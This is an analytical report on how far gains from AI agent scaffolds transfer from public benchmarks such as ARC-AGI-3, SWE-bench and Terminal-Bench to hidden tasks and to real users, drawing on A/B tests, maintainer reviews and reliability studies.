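The first two systems score about the same on the public tasks. Greenblatt's lead over plain GPT-4o grew from 33 points on those tasks to 38 on the hidden ones, while icecuber lost more than half its score. Icecuber uses no language model and searches through combinations of hand-written operations, which may have suited the public tasks better. But GPT-4o's score also fell by nearly half, so much of icecuber's drop probably came from the hidden tasks being harder.

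The two sets are easy to confuse. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* reports that Greenblatt's method seemed to beat the previous record of 34% with an early score of 51%, but the 51% came from the public set.

### Search systems and later models on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 has the same grid format but harder rules. Johan Land's search system reached 72.9% in early February 2026. Days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July. ARC Prize tests models on this benchmark without an agent scaffold, so both models beat the search system's score without one.

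*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, predicts that this will keep happening. It argues that companies eventually build the most general ideas from outside scaffolds into the models they sell, as happened with step-by-step reasoning and o1. On that view, Land's system was an early sign of what later models would do.

The dates alone are weak evidence for this. Deep Think appeared too soon after Land's result to have copied it, though both may have used similar ideas about extra computation. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a model does alone, because a company can run tools or a search procedure on its own servers without showing them.

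Training on similar puzzles could also explain part of the rise. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched colours to the numbers ARC-AGI uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. The foundation concludes that ARC-AGI data is well represented in the model. A company can generate millions of such puzzles and train a model on the checked solutions, so a later model may beat an older scaffold because it was trained on ARC-style puzzles.

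Outside developers can apply to have a scaffold tested on the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize cites the system from Poetiq, another scaffold developer, as an example submission. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 3 percentage points, because the two sets are about equally hard. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private set has 120 tasks, so the rule allows a difference of fewer than four tasks. A scaffold that passes has kept its score on unseen puzzles, but the check does not cover other models or other kinds of work.

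### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games, played on grids of coloured cells, and the agent has to work out the goal as well as the rules. Each completed level earns

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical human tester needed and a is the number the agent used, with a cap slightly above 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent uses 100, the level score is 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count for nothing.

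An agent that cuts its actions on a level from twice the human number to the human number raises its score on that level from 25% to 100%, even though it could already complete the level. A scaffold can therefore raise scores on this benchmark through more efficient play, more completed levels or both.

### Scaffolds built on three games

Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One scaffold, from Duke University, lets the model run Python code to look up and transform its record of past moves. It solved the three original games in about as many actions as people need.

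The Duke scaffold was built using three games, and its effect differed sharply between two others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of TR87 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0.0% on BP35 with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that performance on seen games does not translate to unseen ones, which fits the BP35 result but not the TR87 one. The paper gives no average across all the unseen games, so it does not show which result was more typical.

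### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

The foundation originally planned to produce official ARC-AGI-3 scores without a scaffold, because it wanted to measure models without task-specific help. But a model cannot play a game over many turns without software that selects its input on each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined how that input is selected.

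The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it kept working out the game from scratch. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning between actions and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the start. Both features were already standard in ChatGPT and Codex. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

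ARC Prize then tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in two scaffolds on the semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward whatever notes they choose. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

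| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the highest in each column and come from different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the gain ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. The Provider Adapter runs cost less than the Standard runs at every setting ($17,332 versus $26,098 at maximum effort), so higher spending cannot explain the gain.

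Both columns are scaffold results, since the Standard harness also determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's own products run the model. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports set that figure beside Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

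The same two changes helped Sol on public games and Astra on hidden ones, and neither change contains any strategy for the games. This is some of the clearest evidence that a scaffold gain can carry over to unseen tasks and a newer model. But both models come from OpenAI, which says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so removing that reasoning may hurt them more than it would hurt another company's models. Neither test included a model from another company.

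### Perfect scores on the public games

VISTA is a scaffold that gives the model tools for inspecting the game's images and a written guide to update as it plays. According to Wang and colleagues, VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) cites two more scaffolds with perfect scores on the public games.

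These results are much harder to interpret than Astra's because they do not cover the hidden games. *Schema* (2026) notes that the foundation does not release those games for general academic use. The foundation has published a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Unlike that scaffold, VISTA has to work out each game, but anyone designing a scaffold can study the public games first.

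The models may also have seen the games in training. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so the test set-up in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) hides the games' names and every mention of ARC from the agent. This makes a game harder to recognise, but a model could still identify it from the grids. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) was developed mostly on a single public game. The other 24 were therefore a reasonable check, but according to the paper, only the private set can directly test how well the approach generalises.

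Even a hidden-set score for VISTA would need a baseline, because the foundation has given opposite accounts of which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the hidden games are much harder than the public ones, but the foundation says in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private set. Sol's results in the official scaffold, 13.3% on the public games and an official score of 7.8%, fit the paper's description better. If VISTA scored 80% on hidden games, a plain scaffold's scores on both sets would still be needed to tell whether VISTA had been fitted to the public ones.

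### One agent in three environments

Rodionov tested transfer by running an agent with the same code, prompts and tools on ARC-AGI-3, AGI Maze and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each environment describes the task to the agent and accepts actions in a shared format, so the agent needs no changes. While working on ARC-AGI-3, he developed the instruction to stop and report any uncertainty, then used it unchanged on the other two. The table averages his results over four combinations of model and effort setting. For AGI Maze, it uses the runs in which the agent solved one maze at a time.

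| Environment | Original instruction | Stop and report | Average gain | Range of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 4.3 | +1.37 to +7.29 |
| AGI Maze | 61.0 | 63.3 | 2.4 | +0.68 to +3.37 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 0.7 | −1.50 to +2.25 |

The agent kept about 55% of the gain when tested on AGI Maze and 15% on Terminal-Bench, where the average gain was less than one task out of 89. Starting scores on the two sets of games were almost the same, so the smaller gain on AGI Maze was not due to less room for improvement.

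Differences in computation might explain some of this pattern. With the new instruction, the agent's token costs rose by 2–52% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 7–30% on these maze runs, but by at most 4% on Terminal-Bench, where they fell in one case. Perhaps the agent was rarely unsure enough to stop on Terminal-Bench, so the instruction rarely changed what it did.

The script that took over the decision to reset a game recovered 34–60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent, but extra computation may also explain part of this gain. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the script added 11 points but tripled the cost. The result with GPT-5.6-sol at extra-high effort is better evidence, because the script added 7.3 points and raised the cost by only 11%. The script can only help in games with a "game over" state. Moving routine decisions from the model into code could be useful more widely, but developers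 would need to write a new rule for each environment.

Rodionov also tested whether practice helps agents, and found that it did not always help. Before the scored maze, the agent solved seven tutorial mazes with the same rules and the full map visible. This practice lowered GPT-5.5's average score in all four comparisons, by up to 8.5 points. GPT-5.6-sol gained about 2 points at extra-high effort, while at maximum effort one version of the agent gained slightly and the other lost slightly.

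### Scaffolds that change during a game

In their ARC-AGI-3 experiments, Wang and colleagues let the agent rebuild part of its scaffold while playing. They started with VISTA and added ways for the agent to write its own skills, tools and automatic triggers. Every version could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The table shows average scores on the 25 public games.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
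| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without its written memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA with self-written skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

VISTA reportedly scored 100% with Opus 5, but the same scaffold reached only 59.3% with Opus 4.8 and 25.9% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Without its memory, VISTA did no better than plain Claude Code with Opus 4.8, but it did far better than Codex with Terra.

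Letting the agent change the whole scaffold raised scores by 34.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 17.1 points for Terra, gains too large to be luck. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran a different scaffold ten times on 20 of these games, its average score had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Judging by that spread, the 4.8 points that memory alone added for Terra could be chance.

In the game TR87, the player has to match small symbols. With memory alone, Terra misread the symbols' size, tried one combination after another and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write its own tools, Terra won the whole game in 256 actions after making one that compared the symbols cell by cell. On average, it wrote about 20 tools per game and used them 197 times. Still, no version scored above 9% on BP35.

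Some of the improvement came from more efficient play. Adding skills and tools to VISTA raised Terra's score by 12.3 points, but the average number of completed levels rose only from 4.6 to 4.8 out of 7.3. The limit of 2,000 actions makes the comparison fair in terms of experience with the game. It does not restrict how much the model thinks or how often it runs its tools, so the versions may have used very different amounts of computation.

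The method of adaptation worked across the games. The agent started every game with the same software and wrote new tools as it played. A tool written for one game, such as one that compares symbols, might be useless in another, such as a maze. Wang and colleagues did not test tools from one game on another, so the experiment does not show that any finished scaffold transfers.

The method also helped when Wang and colleagues tested it on five games from EdgeBench, including a theme park simulation and the dungeon game NetHack. This time they started from Claude Code or Codex and had the agent reconsider its scaffold at regular intervals during 12 hours of play. Average scores were 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and 49.8 with GPT-5.4, compared with 48.3 and 45.9 for repeated revision in a fixed scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, revising the scaffold for each task had not beaten simpler methods on average.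 Games may suit this approach better because they give frequent feedback and a tool written early can help for hundreds of moves.

### Revising a scaffold on five games

Lehmann and Vahdati tested the other kind of transfer, in which a finished scaffold has to work on new games. They used nine combinations of model and effort setting, with three independent runs of each:

1. The model writes a complete ARC-AGI-3 scaffold from a nearly empty project, using OpenCode as its coding tool.
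2. The scaffold plays five development games with the same model.
3. The model reads the logs, scores and costs, and can change any part of the scaffold or leave it alone.
4. The new version plays the five games again, and the model gets a second chance to revise it.

All three versions also played 20 held-out public games, and the model never saw those results. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the development games and 2.8 points on the held-out games. The held-out gain was 33% of the development gain, and its 95% range, −1.4 to 7.4 points, includes zero. The first versions scored almost the same on both sets (26.1 and 24.5), so the held-out games were not noticeably harder.

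The revisions suited the five development games better than the held-out games. Selection bias cannot explain the difference, because Lehmann and Vahdati always used the second revision rather than the one with the best score. Of the 27 scaffolds, 15 improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse. In repeated tests of three of them, one gained about 31 points and another lost about 17, so revision clearly helped some scaffolds and harmed others.

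The models changed the scaffold at every opportunity. Keeping whichever of the three versions did best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.5 points (range 0.8 to 8.7). Some of the harm therefore came from replacing a good scaffold with a worse one, which a simple comparison of their development-game scores could have prevented.

These gains look small compared with the 34 points from adapting to each game, but the two experiments used different models and starting scaffolds. They also set different problems, because a scaffold that adapts during play only has to suit the current game, while a finished one has to work in games whose rules its author has never seen.

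### Pokémon

Scaffolds for playing Pokémon can make the game much easier by supplying a map, finding routes or reading the player's position from the game's memory. Developers would have to rebuild those parts for almost any other game. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a scaffold that relied only on images of the screen, so a strong model can finish the game without access to its memory. We can't tell how much the extra help would still improve play without runs of the same model in a richer scaffold.

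Finishing *FireRed* is also weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the game is over 20 years old and complete walkthroughs are easy to find online. A better example is *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after Sol's training cutoff. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which Sol, running in Codex, beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges. Codex was not built for card games, but the demonstration was a single success with no comparison to another scaffold.

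## Evidence from real use

A benchmark's hidden tasks are new to a scaffold's developers, but a program still grades the results, and nobody depends on them. To test whether users benefit from a scaffold gain, researchers need to run the same model in two scaffolds on work that people want done, and have users or reviewers judge the outcome. Companies can do this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each session or user one of two versions.

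Very few tests of agent scaffolds in real use are public, and most of those come from companies describing their own products. None uses the same measure of work quality on a benchmark and with users, so readers can't calculate what share of a benchmark gain carried over to real use.

### Visible plans and shorter memories in OpenHands

The most direct tests come from *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenHands with people using it for their own programming. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes OpenHands. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, the chat window invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. The study covered 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users, but users rated only about 5% of the sessions.

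Two of the four comparisons changed the scaffold. In one, the agent wrote a task list that the user could follow, which raised satisfaction by 3.1%. In the other, the scaffold summarised older messages after 80 steps instead of 120. Simulations on SWE-bench suggested this would save about half a cent per step, and users were no less satisfied.

The other two comparisons were between models, and the differences were larger. Satisfaction with Claude Sonnet 4 was 5.9% higher than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.8% higher than with GPT-5. But both scaffold changes were modest, so these results don't show that models matter more than scaffolds in general.

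Because ratings were scarce, Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict them from features of each session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code to the project. They then estimated satisfaction with each version as

average rating + λ × (average prediction, unrated sessions − average prediction, rated sessions)

where λ is larger when the predictions are more accurate. They report that this narrowed the uncertainty ranges by about 40%, and that the 3.1% gain was statistically significant only with the predictions included. But the predictions had a correlation of just 0.29 with real ratings. By the standard formula, that should narrow a range by only about 4% (1 − √(1 − 0.29²)). Unless the program predicted ratings much better in these particular comparisons, the gain from showing a plan is suggestive at best.

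The study also compared users' ratings with benchmark scores, but only for model changes. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude for four of the seven matching kinds of work. For writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 was 19.0% ahead on the benchmark but 17.9% behind in users' ratings. Some of these comparisons rest on only a few dozen ratings, so the individual figures are rough.

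### Companies' own A/B tests

Cursor, which sells a code editor with its own agent, describes two tests in Jain's *Improving agent with semantic search* (2025) and Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness*. GitHub describes two more tests, of its coding agent Copilot, in *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* and *How we made GitHub Copilot CLI more selective about delegation*. All the figures below are the companies' own claims.

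| Change to the scaffold | Benchmark result | Result with users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor adds semantic search | 12.5% higher accuracy on questions about code | 0.3% more of the agent's code kept |
| Cursor uses a costlier model for summaries | Not reported | Negligible difference in quality |
| Copilot offers 13 core tools, not 40 | 2–5 points more tasks solved | Responses 0.4 seconds faster |
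| Copilot hands less work to helper agents | No figure reported | 23% fewer tool failures, "no quality regression" |

Semantic search finds code by meaning, so a user can ask where a program handles logins without knowing the function's name. Jain says the effect on users was small partly because many requests need no search. A tool that improves results by 12.5% on one request in ten improves them by only 1.25% overall. In projects with at least 1,000 files, the share of code that users kept rose by 2.6%.

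The smaller set of Copilot tools raised benchmark scores, but GitHub's published A/B test result is about speed, so it doesn't show whether users got more correct work. Speed is much easier to measure in real use than quality. For example, Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that the time saved by keeping a connection to OpenAI's servers open persisted after the initial release.

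Cursor judges quality by measuring how much of the agent's code is still in the project after fixed periods. It also has a language model read users' replies. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error message probably wasn't. Neither measure is perfect. For example, bad code can stay in a project because nobody has checked it.

Companies also test only some changes on users. According to GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, the company's engineers tried changes on benchmarks first and ran online experiments only on the most promising ones. This protects users from bad changes, but the experiments can't identify changes that did poorly on the benchmarks and would still have helped users.

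Cursor later removed semantic search. In the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor staff said that newer models had become so good at ordinary text search that the tool no longer helped meaningfully. One user objected that it had become harder to search for a concept without knowing its name. Staff replied that the agent now tries several search terms at once, but they gave no figures. If Cursor is right, a gain it had confirmed with real users disappeared within about a year as models improved.

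### Patches that pass the tests but fail the review

Automatic tests can accept code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

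The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

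Some rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. The agents weren't given a chance to respond to the reviews, as human developers normally are, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do.

METR used only one scaffold, so its study doesn't measure how much of a scaffold's gain would remain after maintainers review the patches. Suppose a new scaffold raises the share of patches that pass the tests from 60% to 70%. If maintainers accept half of the passing patches with either scaffold, the gain shrinks from 10 points to 5. If they reject all the additional patches as badly written, it shrinks to zero. Something close to this happened between two models in the study. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches failed on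 code quality, and the share that maintainers accepted barely rose.

METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. The rule against editing test files helped Claude Haiku 4.5 on C++ but also discourages new tests, a drawback that would therefore not have counted against it in this review.

### The same average with different reliability

Someone who relies on an agent also needs to know whether it will succeed again on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on GAIA and on 26 customer service tasks from TAU-bench. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated tool failures and with changed data formats. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only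 slightly, and hardly at all on GAIA.

One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and one that it solves half the time counts as 0.

The three invented scaffolds from the earlier pass@k example all have a pass@1 of 48%, but their consistency is 0.62 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.92 for C. B solves the most tasks at least once, so it is a good choice for someone who can check each answer and try again. C would be easier to trust without supervision, provided that its owner knows which half of the tasks it can do. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

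The models handled tool failures well, but several did noticeably worse when the same instructions were reworded. A prompt tuned to a benchmark's exact wording could have the same weakness, but Rabanser and colleagues could not compare scaffolds because they used only one per benchmark.

Real requests also leave information out. Cursor tries to reproduce this in its own benchmark, CursorBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's tasks come from real Cursor sessions and are deliberately ambiguous. Cursor claims that CursorBench scores agree with its measurements of real use.

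Users can supply missing details and correct mistakes as the agent works. People sent OpenHands a median of 10 messages per session, whereas an agent on SWE-bench gets one description and no further help. A scaffold gain can therefore be smaller in practice than on a benchmark. If a scaffold prevents a mistake that the user would have caught in the next message, it saves the user some time, but on a benchmark, preventing the same mistake would turn a failure into a success.

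### How Claude Code got worse in spring 2026

A deployed scaffold can also get worse while the model stays the same. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
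- On 26 March, an update was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

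The second change is the most relevant to transfer. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model's earlier reasoning greatly improved the scores of two OpenAI models. Claude Code's users had problems when its scaffold discarded the same kind of information, so keeping it apparently matters for ordinary programming and for another company's models too. However, Anthropic doesn't report how much the bug lowered the quality of the work.

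The prompt instruction shows that benchmarks can fail to detect a loss as well as exaggerate a gain. The 3% drop could be partly luck, since Anthropic ran several evaluations and reports the one where the score fell, but that is less likely because two models showed the same drop.

These accounts are weaker evidence than an A/B test because they have no comparison group. The first two problems also overlapped, and the three changes affected different groups of users at different times. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

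### Gains that benchmarks miss

A benchmark can also understate how much a scaffold feature helps users. The task list in OpenHands may be an example. Without it, the agent was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand the user, perhaps because users who can see the plan notice misunderstandings early, which can't happen on a benchmark with no user.

Project-specific instructions may help an agent in real use by telling it how to build the software, which style to follow and what reviewers expect. Loading these instructions automatically would not raise a scaffold's score on a benchmark whose projects don't include any. METR thinks better prompting could prevent many of the rejections for poor code quality, but it did not test this.

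The closest evidence is about instructions written for one kind of work. According to GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*, the company replaced the search tools in its code-reviewing agent with those from its general coding agent, Copilot CLI. In benchmark tests, reviews then cost more and caught fewer problems. In the logs, the agent browsed widely through the project, as it might before writing new code. GitHub kept the new tools but rewrote the instructions to tell the agent to start from the changed lines, form specific questions and read only the code needed to answer them.

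In production, reviews then cost about 20% less than in the control group, and GitHub reports no loss of quality. Similar instructions did not bring the same benefit to Copilot CLI, whose users often need the agent to explore a project. The savings were therefore specific to code review, which is not a problem for a product that only reviews code.
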